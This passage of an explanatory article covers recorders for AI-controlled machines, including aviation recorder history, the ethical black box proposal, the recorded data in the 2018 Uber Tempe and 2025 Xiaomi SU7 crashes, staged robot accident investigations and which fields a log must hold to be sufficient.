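# Flight recorders for AI-controlled machines: synchronised logs, replay, accident investigation and certification

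## What a flight recorder for an AI-controlled machine is

A flight recorder for an AI-controlled machine is a device or software module that stores selected data about what the machine's sensors picked up, what its software computed and what its motors did, so that people can examine the data later. The name comes from aviation, where airliners have carried crash-protected recorders since the late 1950s. Ordinary cars have a simpler version that keeps a few seconds of data around a collision. Makers of delivery robots, care robots and similar machines choose what logging to build in. In June 2026, however, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require manufacturers of self-driving road vehicles to fit a recorder, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

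A recorder is needed more when software controls the machine, because investigators can't ask a control program what it detected and why it acted as it did, as they could ask a surviving driver or pilot. The sensor readings and internal values behind the program's last command stay in working memory for only a fraction of a second before new ones replace them, so they are lost unless a recorder copies them first.

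### Sensing, deciding, acting

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, describe any intelligent robot as a loop in which the robot collects sense data, an internal process uses the data to make a decision, and commands go out to the motors. They admit that this is a simplification, since real robots contain many connected systems, but it is enough to show where a recorder can take its data.

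A small wheeled robot that delivers groceries along the pavement is one example of an AI-controlled machine. Its software turns camera images into a list of objects (such as a pedestrian two metres ahead, moving left), picks a path and sends a speed to each wheel. As the robot moves, its cameras capture new images and the loop repeats, many times a second. An engineer can record data from this loop between the sensors and the software, inside the software, between the software and the motors, and at the wheels, where a sensor measures the resulting motion.

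Each tap helps an investigator locate the fault. If the robot runs into the pedestrian's leg and the images show the pedestrian but the object list does not, the fault lies in perception. If the list includes the pedestrian and the software still commanded "forward", the path planning failed. If the command was "stop" and the wheels kept turning, investigators would check the brakes before the AI. An investigator with only the wheel data cannot tell these cases apart. The middle tap is harder to record on some machines because a learned controller, a neural network that produces some or all of the decisions, may go from image to motor command without producing a list of objects. Investigators can then record only a large array of numbers from inside it.

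A recorder should also not interfere with the machine's control loop. In the draft standard *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) require data to flow only from robot to recorder, so that recording cannot alter what the robot does. They concede that letting a robot answer a user's "Why did you just do that?" would be attractive but would break this rule, because the robot would have to read its own recorder.

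### The basic terms

The delivery robot can supply an example of each term that the subject needs.

- A recorder is the device or software module that stores the data: here, a sealed memory unit under the robot's cargo bay.
- A log is the stored sequence of time-stamped data that a recorder produces: the robot's log for Tuesday afternoon runs from the shop door to the collision and a little beyond.
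- A timestamp is the time, read from some clock, that the recorder attaches to an entry: 14:02:07.350 beside an image of the kerb.
- Replay means running the machine's software again on recorded data: an engineer feeds the robot's last ten seconds of images into the same software on an office computer and checks whether it misses the pedestrian again.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use: the robot's maker argues to a city council that the robot may use pavements at walking pace, and supports the argument with braking tests and logs from trial runs.

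Logs hold two kinds of entry. Time-series data are values stored at short, regular intervals, such as the robot's speed recorded ten times a second. An event flag is a time-stamped entry marking that something happened, such as "remote operator took control".

### Four recorders that people confuse

Newspapers call almost any of these devices a black box, but the devices differ in who reads them, how much data they keep and what people can learn from them.

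| Recorder | Who reads it | How long the data last | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flight data recorder | Air accident investigators | At least the last 25 hours of operation | What did the aircraft do, and what were the crew and autopilot commanding? |
| Event data recorder (EDR) of an ordinary car | Crash investigators | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 in new US cars | How fast was the car going, and was anyone braking? |
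| Data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) | Regulators and investigators | Ordinary driving as well as crashes, for a period that law and regulation set | Was a person or the automated system driving, and how did the system act? |
| Developer's debugging log | The engineers who build the machine | As long as the developer chooses | Which part of the software went wrong, and on what input? |

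The aircraft recorder captures the most data of the three recorders that outsiders read. Large commercial aircraft must carry two, one for flight data and one for cockpit sounds, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2020). Newly built aircraft in the United States must record at least 88 quantities, and some record more than 1,000, including flap position and autopilot mode, according to *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, a guide from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes. Even so, the board treats the recordings as one of many tools for finding a probable cause.

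A car's EDR holds far less, and it keeps data only when a trigger occurs. A trigger is a condition that makes a recorder save data it would otherwise overwrite. For the EDR, this is a physical shock above a set threshold, or the firing of an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset. The US regulation began in 2006 with five seconds of pre-crash data at two readings a second, or about ten readings of speed. Research by NHTSA, the road safety regulator, later found that five seconds often missed the decisive manoeuvre in crashes at junctions and in cars that ran off the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) therefore phases in, from September 2028, a requirement for 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or about 200 readings. A car that brushes a pedestrian at low speed may still save nothing, because the contact may not set off the trigger.

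The DSSAD records whether a person or the machine was driving. Regulations require it for vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. The EDR was not meant to show who was driving, a question that hardly arose before automation. In a comment to NHTSA, a group within the engineers' association IEEE called the DSSAD a "Scientific Witness" that distinguishes human from machine operation. The group was lobbying for the IEEE's own DSSAD standard at the time, but the distinction is sound, because an EDR trace of a car that failed to brake looks much the same whether a person or a computer was driving.

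The debugging log differs from the other three in purpose more than in technology. Developers write it for themselves, in whatever format suits them, and delete it when they please. It can still help investigators. *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006) points out that aircraft carry many memory devices designed only for maintenance, and that investigators have used them. But nothing guarantees that a debugging log will exist, survive the crash or be unedited when the company hands it over.

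### From airliners to robots

Regulators wanted aircraft recorders well before anyone could build a good one. After a series of airline crashes in the early 1940s, the US Civil Aeronautics Board required a recording device, but rescinded the rule in 1944 because wartime shortages had held up development. A second rule, in 1947, lasted a year. A third, in 1957, required larger, high-flying airliners to have a crash-protected recorder by July 1958 that logged altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration against time. Early models scratched these values onto metal foil. The foil moved at six inches an hour, Grossi writes, so a whole accident could occupy a tenth of an inch, and investigators read it through a microscope.

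Seven Comets, the first jet airliners, crashed between 1952 and 1954, killing 110 people. At a meeting of experts on the crashes, the Australian fuel chemist David Warren realised that the people best placed to explain them were dead, and that a wire dictaphone he had just seen at a trade fair could have recorded their voices. The National Museum of Australia's *Black box flight recorders* describes the prototype that followed, which stored four hours of cockpit sound and eight instrument readings, taken four times a second, on steel wire. Australian authorities showed little interest until British ones did. The United States required voice recorders from 1966.

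The list of recorded quantities then grew, often because investigators had lacked the data they needed. Two fatal Boeing 737 crashes led the NTSB to press for records of both the pilots' control inputs and the resulting movement of the control surfaces. Comparing command and result in the same way distinguishes a planning fault from a brake fault in the delivery robot.

Short recording times remained a problem for longer. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of its runway, came down to 100 feet and passed over two aircraft on the ground before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was, the two-hour voice recorder had overwritten the approach. Although the pilots were alive, the NTSB lacked direct evidence of how they had perceived the scene and made their decisions. The Federal Aviation Administration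 has now raised the minimum from two hours to 25 for newly built aircraft, in *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). Robots could have the same problem, since their operators may learn of a near miss on a pavement only when someone complains the next day.

### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed extending this idea to robots. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) argues that robots and autonomous systems should continuously record sensor data and relevant internal status data. The paper calls the device an ethical black box, and Winfield later explained the name in a footnote: "Because it would be unethical not to have one."

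1. To establish who is accountable for a robot accident, people must discover how and why the robot caused it.
2. They cannot properly discover this without a continuous record of the robot's sensor readings and internal status.
3. Robots are unlikely to win public trust without the transparency that such a record gives.
4. Therefore all robots should carry, as standard, the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder.

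The case for a flight recorder rests mostly on the claim that nobody can investigate an accident properly without its record. Winfield's blog post *The case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) calls this "impossible", which is too strong given aviation's own history. Commercial aircraft carried no crash recorders when the Comets crashed, yet the inquiry traced the disasters to metal fatigue. The claim is much more convincing for faulty decisions than for broken parts, because fatigue leaves marks in the wreckage and a wrong classification by the delivery robot's software does not. Jirotka's later article for the Bavarian research institute bidt is more careful, describing it as "more or less impossible" to find out what the robot was doing and why without the device.

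A record of a decision may also fail to explain it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), which adopts the proposal, says that a record of internal states should let an investigator find out "exactly why" a robot decided wrongly. That record would come from an ethical governor, a module that applies ethical rules that engineers have written in code. A log of this module can list the rules it applied, but a neural network has no written rules to list, so whether a record can explain its decisions needs separate treatment.

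The premise about trust rests on an analogy with flying, not on measurements of what robot users think. Jirotka's own account of the analogy weakens the case for relying on the recorder alone. In the bidt article, Jirotka attributes part of the public's trust in air travel to investigations that people perceive as impartial, and writes that the recorder provides safety through its place in such a process. A manufacturer could install a perfect recorder but keep the data to itself, which would give the public no transparency.

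A recorder costs money and stores data about people's homes, so the argument justifies fitting one only to robots that can do harm worth investigating, not to all robots. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues answer that accidents are inevitable and will be more common among robots that share homes, shops and streets with untrained people than among factory robots in cages. This is a forecast, and the accident record they could find was thin. A search of US workplace accident reports since 1984 returned 43 robot accidents, 29 of them fatal. Their reasoning is good for care and delivery robots, which may work near frail users or children, but weaker for machines too small and slow to hurt anybody.

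### Three uses, three sets of data

Accident investigation was the motive for the proposal, but the 2022 draft standard also lists debugging among the benefits, and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* says a robot's ethics should be transparent to the people who certify it as well as to accident investigators. These three uses place competing demands on the design of a recorder.

Debugging needs the widest data, including raw images and intermediate values, because a developer looking for a fault does not know beforehand which part of the software contains it. Certification needs data from a great deal of ordinary operation, because a safety case covers future use in general and a log of one collision cannot support it. Under the new UN rules, for instance, the manufacturer must show that an automated driving system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", with evidence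 from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. Accident investigation needs a narrower record that survives the impact and that nobody with a stake in the outcome could have altered, because outsiders must reconstruct one particular minute and may have to defend their reconstruction against the manufacturer.

A recorder built for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another. A twenty-second record of a car's speed and braking will not help a developer learn why the perception software missed a cyclist. The developer's logs might quickly reveal the cause, but they are stored on the company's servers, so an investigator has to ask for them.

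## Accident investigation from recorded data

Companies sometimes give investigators their engineering logs when asked. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with an automated driving system developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber gave its recordings of the trip to the NTSB, which published the data from the final seconds almost line by line.

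An accident investigation must establish what happened, why it happened, and what changes would stop it happening again, according to the framework for robot accidents that Winfield and colleagues drafted in 2020. Because the purpose is to learn, the NTSB does not assign legal fault. The Tempe recordings showed almost completely what happened, but only partly why.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

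The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. An Uber employee, called a vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car tracked its surroundings with eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, a roof-mounted sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's final crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

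| Seconds before impact (speed) | What the system took her to be | Path it predicted | What happened in the car | Recorded data behind the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 (44.3 mph) | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way | System began tracking her and estimated her speed | Radar output |
| 5.2 (44.6 mph) | "Other" (unknown object) | Standing still | System treated her as a new object with no history | Lidar output, stored label |
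| 4.2 (44.8 mph) | Vehicle | Standing still | System started again without a history | Lidar output, stored label |
| 3.9 (44.8 mph) | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | System kept its course | Stored label and predicted path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 (44.7 mph) | Vehicle and "other" by turns | Standing still and along the left lane by turns | System dropped the history at each change | Stored labels and predicted paths |
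| 2.6 (44.6 mph) | Bicycle | Standing still | System started again without a history | Lidar output, stored label |
| 2.5 (44.6 mph) | Bicycle | Along the left lane | System kept its course | Stored label and predicted path |
| 1.5 (43.8 mph) | "Other" | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | System planned to steer round her to the right | Stored motion plan |
| 1.2 (43.2 mph) | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Steering round became impossible; one second of "action suppression" began | Predicted path, stored motion plan |
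| 0.2 (40.5 mph) | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Suppression ended; system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown | Planned and executed actions |
| 0.02 (39.0 mph) | – | – | Operator turned the wheel, which disengaged the system | Steering input |
| 0.7 after impact (37 mph) | – | – | Operator braked | Braking input |

The software used each object's label to predict its movement. It combined the object's earlier positions with a goal based on the label, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. The woman was in the system's view for more than five seconds, but the software never predicted that she would cross, because it kept discarding her earlier positions and, when it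 briefly held a label, predicted that she would travel along the lane. Uber had also not designed the software to give pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

Action suppression, a deliberate feature of Uber's software, delayed braking for one second after the system detected an emergency. The software defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), or for a sharper change in braking than a set limit. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which would have made the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the system would brake to its limit only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise,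 it sounded an alert and slowed gently.

The logged speeds allow a rough check on this. At 43.2 mph the car covered about 19 metres a second, so with 1.2 seconds left the woman was about 22 metres ahead. A car braking at Uber's limit needs about 27 metres to stop from that speed, which is consistent with the system treating the crash as unavoidable. But Tempe police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres, not counting the brief delay before the brakes take effect. Full braking at that point would have removed most of the car's speed before impact, even if it had not quite prevented the crash.

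### How investigators got the data, and what the data left out

Uber's data covered the preparations in its garage and about 39 minutes on public roads. At the investigators' request, the company also supplied a playback of the sensor readings and the car's motion before the crash. The investigators worked through the sensor output to build the timeline. The most useful entries were the software's records of each label and predicted path, and of the actions it planned and carried out. Raw lidar readings alone would have shown a woman crossing a road and a car failing to stop, but not whether perception or planning had failed.

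The Volvo's own control modules were the investigators' one source of data that Uber had not built. They keep between 8 and 15 seconds of data around an impact, and the board found that these data agreed with Uber's log on the car's motion. The modules could not confirm how Uber's software had classified the woman. Uber's system switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted pedestrian detection whenever it was driving, so the module that logs those functions held nothing about their operation on the trip. The account of how the software classified her therefore rests on Uber's own data. There is some reason to believe this account, because it counts heavily against Uber.

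The car slowed from 44.8 mph to 39 mph in the last four seconds before impact. The stored plans show that most of this was for a right turn at the next junction, which the system had decided to slow down for 3.6 seconds before impact. A recorder that stored only speed could have misled the investigators into seeing a late reaction to the pedestrian. Even with the stored plans, a communication delay makes it unclear whether the gentle slowdown planned 0.2 seconds before impact had begun when the operator took the wheel.

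The video was also a poor guide to what a driver could have seen. On the forward-facing cameras the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that no driver could have reacted in time. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour in the following days found it considerably brighter than in the recording. Four nights after the crash, police ran a test with the same car moving at 5 mph. The officer at the wheel could see a colleague standing with a bicycle near the median when the car was 637 feet from the impact site. A person may see much more on a dark street than a particular camera and lens can record.

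The board judged what an attentive operator could have done by combining the logged positions with braking tests and research on where drivers look in curves. The car left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the crash site. The board concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond.

The operator was looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which operators reported events to Uber, and that her own phone was in her purse. But the tablet's log showed no interaction after she re-engaged the system 19 minutes and 12 seconds before the crash. The camera facing her showed her gazing towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, but the phone was out of its view. Tempe police obtained records from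 the companies behind her video apps, which showed that her account had streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58. No recorder on the car could have supplied this evidence, and without it investigators could only have strongly suspected that she was looking at her phone.

Interviews and company documents showed that Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one about five months before the crash, that it had no safety division, and that its supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras that faced operators. The reviews they did carry out found that 18 operators had broken the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash. Uber's fleet had also driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they met people crossing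 away from crosswalks, so the company could have foreseen the gap in the software.

The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Not everyone would put them in that order. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", cases in which a human operator is blamed for a failure that was not entirely within that person's control. The log gives this view some support, because the system had tracked an object for more than five seconds but alerted the operator only a fifth of a second before impact. The board also acknowledged that people are very poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails. But the operator was watching television while in charge of a car in testing, and the board found that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.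 Recorded data can fix the sequence of events to a tenth of a second, but it can't settle which cause to put first, because that depends on how much vigilance one can fairly expect of a person alone in such a car.

### How the first account changed

The board issued preliminary findings in May 2018, and some of the figures differ from those in the final report. KJZZ's *Preliminary Report*, an Arizona radio station's summary of the findings, puts the first detection at six seconds before impact and the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds. The final report gives 5.6 and 1.2 seconds. The first difference may be rounding, but the second cannot be. The final timeline mentions two data points between 1.5 and 1.2 seconds, which suggests one reading every tenth of a second and therefore a difference of a single reading. The board's published explanation of the timeline does not account for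 the change.

The description of the braking changed more than the numbers did between the preliminary and final reports. In May the board relayed Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving, and reported that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report was more exact, describing a braking limit, a one-second suppression of braking, and an alert that sounded too late to be useful. The board also reported at first that street lighting did not directly illuminate the place where the woman crossed, but later found that the lamps lit her path well enough for the operator to have seen her. Early accounts of a machine's behaviour depend on the manufacturer's description, and here the board needed the full data and a night visit to the street to improve on it.

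### A company publishes its own timeline

At about 22:44 on 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Tongling, in eastern China, and caught fire, killing three university students. Roadworks had closed the carriageway and diverted traffic into the opposite lanes. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), an assistance function that steers and controls speed on motorways while the driver remains responsible. Three days after the crash, Xiaomi released part of the car's log as a timeline, which *小米SU7高速碰撞起火酿惨剧* (孙 and 张, 2025) reprinted in the Qilu Evening News.

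| Clock time | Entry that Xiaomi published |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA on, speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alarm |
| 22:36:48 | Prompt to the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Obstacle warning; car requests deceleration and starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over; wheel 22.0625 degrees left, brake pedal 31 percent |
| 22:44:26 | Wheel 1.0625 degrees right, brake pedal 38 percent |
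| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the concrete barrier |
| 22:44:28 | Automatic emergency call triggers |

Outsiders could check these entries against one another, but the timing around the crash is imprecise. Steering angles are given to a sixteenth of a degree, while times are given in whole seconds and the impact only as a two-second window. The obstacle warning could therefore have come anywhere from about one second to about four seconds before the crash. Newspapers interpreted the same entries differently. 孙 and 张 counted about two seconds from warning to impact. *小米SU7事故后:人机共驾事故责任边界在哪?* (2025), from the Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报), put the impact one to three seconds after the driver took over, and *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), a feature in another Chinese paper, put it one second after. The feature also reported that the warning came about 64 metres from the obstacle. That figure may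 have been calculated from the timeline rather than measured independently, since a car at 116 km/h covers 64 metres in two seconds.

The published entries contain no camera images, list of detected objects or predicted paths, so nobody outside could tell why the warning came late. The car might have missed the barrier until the last moment, or detected it earlier and misjudged it. For the Tempe crash, readers can settle that kind of question from the second and third columns of the timeline. Outside experts told Huang (2025), in *Families Demand Answers After Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash*, that the perception algorithm seemed to have trouble with temporary roadblocks, which is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess.

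The log entries Xiaomi released include two alerts about the driver's behaviour, from about 16 and 8 minutes before the crash. They may well be accurate, but a prompt at 22:36 to hold the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver's hands were at 22:44. A company that chooses which entries to release can lead readers to blame the driver without publishing anything false.

Xiaomi said that its automatic emergency braking does not respond to cones, water-filled barriers, stones or animals. Huang wrote on 2 April that the company had not yet said whether the braking triggered, and a newspaper reported the next day that it had not triggered. The timeline also did not show why the car burned or whether the doors would open, and Xiaomi had not been able to examine the wreck.

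Xiaomi submitted driving data and system logs to the police on 31 March, according to Shen, a reporter for Jiemian, and a special team took up the case. But road accident reports and forensic findings are usually not public in China, as Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash* noted when covering a later accident. One expert who spoke to the Southern Metropolis Daily wanted carmakers to upload emergency-braking records and takeover times in real time, and a third party to hold the data to keep it objective.

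In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s for a software update because the highway assistant might fail to recognise or respond properly to extreme scenarios, according to the OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025). The recall is relevant to the investigator's third question, what to change, and it makes the experts' guess more plausible, but it does not establish what the software detected in Tongling.

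### Rehearsing an investigation with robots

Nobody can check the findings about a real crash against what happened, because only the evidence is available. Staged accidents allow this check because the organisers know what happened. RoboTIPS, a five-year research project led from Bristol and Oxford, set out to stage several accidents involving robots that work among people, using the ethical black box as the recorder.

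The 2020 framework divides an investigation into four stages: gathering information, analysing the facts, drawing conclusions, and putting remedies in place. For the analysis, Winfield and colleagues adopt why-because analysis. Investigators list the events and the "unevents", things that should have happened but did not. For each proposed cause, they ask whether the outcome would still have occurred without it, and they draw the links that pass this test as a graph with the accident at the top. Because witnesses can be unreliable, investigators should support any causal inference from testimony with physical or recorded evidence.

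In a fictional example of the method, Rose, an elderly woman with a care robot, falls while reaching for a high cupboard, and the robot does not call for help. A paramedic describes it as moving about aimlessly. Its log shows that its connection to the smart-home hub had been dropping on and off for a day, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose apparently did not understand. The graph has two accidents at the top, the fall and the failure to raise the alarm. The robot did not cause the fall. The alarm failed because every way of raising it had broken down. Rose was out of earshot and was not wearing her alert bracelet, disinfectant had probably damaged the robot's sensors, and the hub connection, which the bracelet also needed, had dropped out. Because the evidence is fictional too, the example demonstrates the reasoning but cannot show that a real log would have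 held what the investigators needed.

The project's first design for a real rehearsal was also set in a care flat. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, proposed an actor as an 85-year-old resident, a neighbour who would not know that an accident was coming, and a genuine healthcare professional as the paramedic. Outside investigators would then get one day with the written testimony and the recorder's data. The team planned to log voice recordings and the robot's estimate of the user's state, because they expected anything the robot and the resident said to each other to be crucial.

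*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse accident that volunteers acted out in Bristol in February 2024. It involved an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the arms to help with lifting. "Paul" wore the device and "Mike" supervised him, while others played a second supervisor, a senior manager, a paramedic and the manufacturer's representative. Only Paul knew the whole script. Two volunteer investigators, who knew only the type of robot, arrived afterwards, interviewed the cast and read the log.

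The recorder took 12 values once a second and sent them by Bluetooth to a laptop. Six came from the muscle sensors on the wearer's arms and the control decisions based on them, and the other six gave the position, torque and temperature of the two elbow joints. On the day, an unplanned fault lost the muscle-sensor data.

Mike fell during a scuffle with Paul. He said that Paul had used the exoskeleton's extra strength to push him, which Paul denied. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at that time, which supported Paul's account. But the muscle readings were missing, and the investigators reported only low confidence. The sampling rate is another reason for caution, although the paper does not mention it. A recorder that takes one reading a second could miss a shove that lasts less than a second.

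Paul then went back to work alone against advice, and a box fell on his face. He said the suit had stopped responding and kept him from protecting himself. The senior manager thought Paul was upset and had probably made a wrong movement. Both accounts were plausible, but every value in the log dropped to zero at the moment of the fall. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power, which supported Paul's account. They were right, because the organisers had cut the power as part of the script.

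A motor's temperature cannot fall to zero in a second, so a zero temperature reading means a dead sensor or a broken data link and is not direct evidence about the joint. Paul's account of a suit that would not move supported the power-cut explanation, as did the paramedic's difficulty in moving his arm because the exoskeleton had gone stiff.

The investigators recommended a minimum distance between the wearer and co-workers, and a binding rule to stop when a senior manager says so. They also asked for a fail-safe to keep the suit from freezing under load, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors. They recommended the alarm because of the accidental fault, which was not in the script.

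Winfield and colleagues conclude that the recorder played a critical role. This is fair for the power loss, but the exercise had no second team working from the interviews alone to show how much the log added. Paul's account and the stiff arm might have led such a team to the same answer with less confidence. Winfield and colleagues accept that they cannot repeat such an exercise exactly, and note that a real investigation would take weeks or months and a larger team. Two people needed only a day here, partly because the power was either on or off, and its loss appeared in the log as a row of zeros. A misjudged pedestrian, as in Tempe, leaves no such clear trace, and a log of joint positions and temperatures would not have revealed it.

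## What has to be recorded

In the Bristol warehouse exercise, either a loss of power or a broken link to the laptop could have filled the exoskeleton's log with zeros. If a recorder on the suit with its own power supply had logged the battery level, the reading would have shown which fault had occurred.

A log is sufficient for a question if any two runs of the machine with different answers to that question always leave different logs. In symbols, let L(r) be the log that run r leaves and A(r) the answer for that run. The log is sufficient if L(r) = L(s) implies A(r) = A(s) for all possible runs r and s. There is then a rule for getting the answer from the log, although nobody may know it yet.

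Whether a log is sufficient depends on the question. An EDR's speed trace is sufficient to establish a car's speed but not who was driving. Adding a field never makes a log less sufficient, because the extra field can only separate runs that used to look alike. Showing a gap is much easier than ruling one out, because one pair of runs with the same log but different answers proves that something is missing, whereas a proof of sufficiency has to cover everything the machine could do. The test is therefore most useful before anyone builds the recorder, when an engineer can check the planned fields by trying to invent such a pair.

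Designers of logs seldom seem to start from what investigators will need. Olegård and Axelsson (2024), in *When is logging sufficient?*, write that little is known about what logs should contain to help investigators of cyberattacks, and that ordinary logs hold too much information or too little. Butin, Chicote and Le Métayer, in *Log Design for Accountability*, make a similar complaint about logs of how companies handle personal data. Robot logs also tend to begin as developers' tools, so they probably have the same problem. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) points out that even careful designers cannot list every relevant event in advance, and recommends a standard log format that engineers can extend. For example, if the log of an accident showed only that a bumper had touched something, engineers could start recording the resistance that the bumper met.

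### Flags, intermediate results and raw data

A recorder can store event flags, the software's intermediate results (detected objects, predicted paths and the chosen plan) or raw sensor data. The table compares them on three questions that investigators ask.

| Stored data | What happened? | Which part failed? | Would a fix have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event flags | Who or what was driving, and when it braked or handed over | Only if the software detected its own fault | No |
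| Intermediate results | The scene as the software represented it | Planning and braking faults; perception faults only with outside evidence | For changes to planning, often; for changes to perception, no |
| Raw sensor data | The scene itself, within the sensors' range | Only if engineers can also establish what the software computed | For changes to perception as well, until the machine would have moved differently |

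Event flags are mainly useful for establishing who was responsible. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a study by the British research company TRL, describes flags that show whether the automated system was in control, when it began an emergency manoeuvre and whether it asked a person to take over. In Great Britain, if a flag showed that the system was in control, the company that holds the vehicle's authorisation would be legally liable, not the person on board. The flags are nearly useless for finding the technical fault. For example, a delivery robot would record "automation on", "collision detected" and "stopped" whether its detector missed a pedestrian or its planner ignored one it had detected.

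Intermediate results distinguish those two robots, as Uber's stored labels and predicted paths did in Tempe. But if the object list contains no pedestrian, it does not show whether the detector missed her or a parked van hid her from every sensor. Investigators need a picture of the street, or a witness, to tell which happened.

Engineers can also use stored results to test some fixes without the sensor data. They could use the positions that Uber's software logged to check whether a version that kept the pedestrian's earlier positions each time her label changed would have predicted her crossing. They could not test a better classifier this way, because a classifier takes sensor data as its input.

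Raw data do not by themselves show what the software did at the time, because the same images can lead to different decisions if the computer was overloaded and skipped some of them. Engineers can sometimes recover the original decisions by running the software again, but the rerun is exact only if the recorder captured every input. A recorder that keeps both raw data and intermediate results lets them check the rerun against the original.

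### Items that are easily forgotten

For each item below there are two runs that leave the same log if the recorder omits it.

- Software and model version. After an overnight update, the same images may produce a different path. Because people mislabel versions, the safer entry is a hash, a short number computed from the software file that changes if anyone alters a single bit.
- Configuration. Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own pedestrian detection whenever it drove. In a log without the settings, a detector that someone has switched off looks the same as one that failed to react.
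- Calibration, the stored measurements of where each sensor sits and points. A camera knocked two degrees sideways misplaces a person 20 metres away by about 70 centimetres, which can put her outside the robot's path. The images alone would not distinguish this from an arithmetic error in the software.
- Maps. A robot that drives off a kerb may have misread the street, or it may have followed a map with a ramp that builders have since removed.
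- Messages from outside. A robot that pulls out into traffic may have misjudged a gap or obeyed a remote operator who told it to go. *In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles* (2018) adds messages from other vehicles and roadside stations, which can also change what a car does. German law covers external commands, network delay and software status, as Chapman (2022) reports in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a review for the UK government.
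- Dropped messages. A camera may produce an image that never reaches the detector because a queue was full. If the recorder copies images at the camera, the log shows a pedestrian in plain view and a detector that apparently missed her. Numbering each message, and logging which numbers arrived, exposes the loss.
- The outcome. A robot without a contact sensor may have stopped because it hit someone's foot or because it was waiting at a kerb, and its speed log is the same for both. Somebody has to add the injuries afterwards, since no sensor on the machine measures them.

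A learned controller needs further entries. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training. The recorder can hold a hash of the weights if the maker archives the file. Some controllers also draw random numbers to choose among several plausible paths, so two runs with identical images and weights can end differently. Recording the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, lets engineers repeat the draws if the software makes them in the same order. Storing the path the controller chose is safer and takes little space. A path of 50 points with two four-byte coordinates each takes 400 bytes, or about 14 megabytes an hour at ten paths a second.

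Designers can train a network that produces no list of objects to output one as a by-product. But if the car's driving does not depend on that list, finding a pedestrian on it does little to explain why the car failed to stop. Regulators have begun to discuss the problem. A Japanese status update, summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, records agreement that finding root causes matters for such systems and that rules should not treat them as a special case. A common list of required data will work badly for them if it relies on detected objects, so raw sensor data matter more for these machines than for modular ones.

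### The storage sum

If adding fields never hurts sufficiency, the obvious policy is to store everything. Eight cameras with 1920 × 1080 pixels, three bytes a pixel and 30 frames a second rule this out for most machines:

8 × 1,920 × 1,080 × 3 × 30 ≈ 1.5 billion bytes a second

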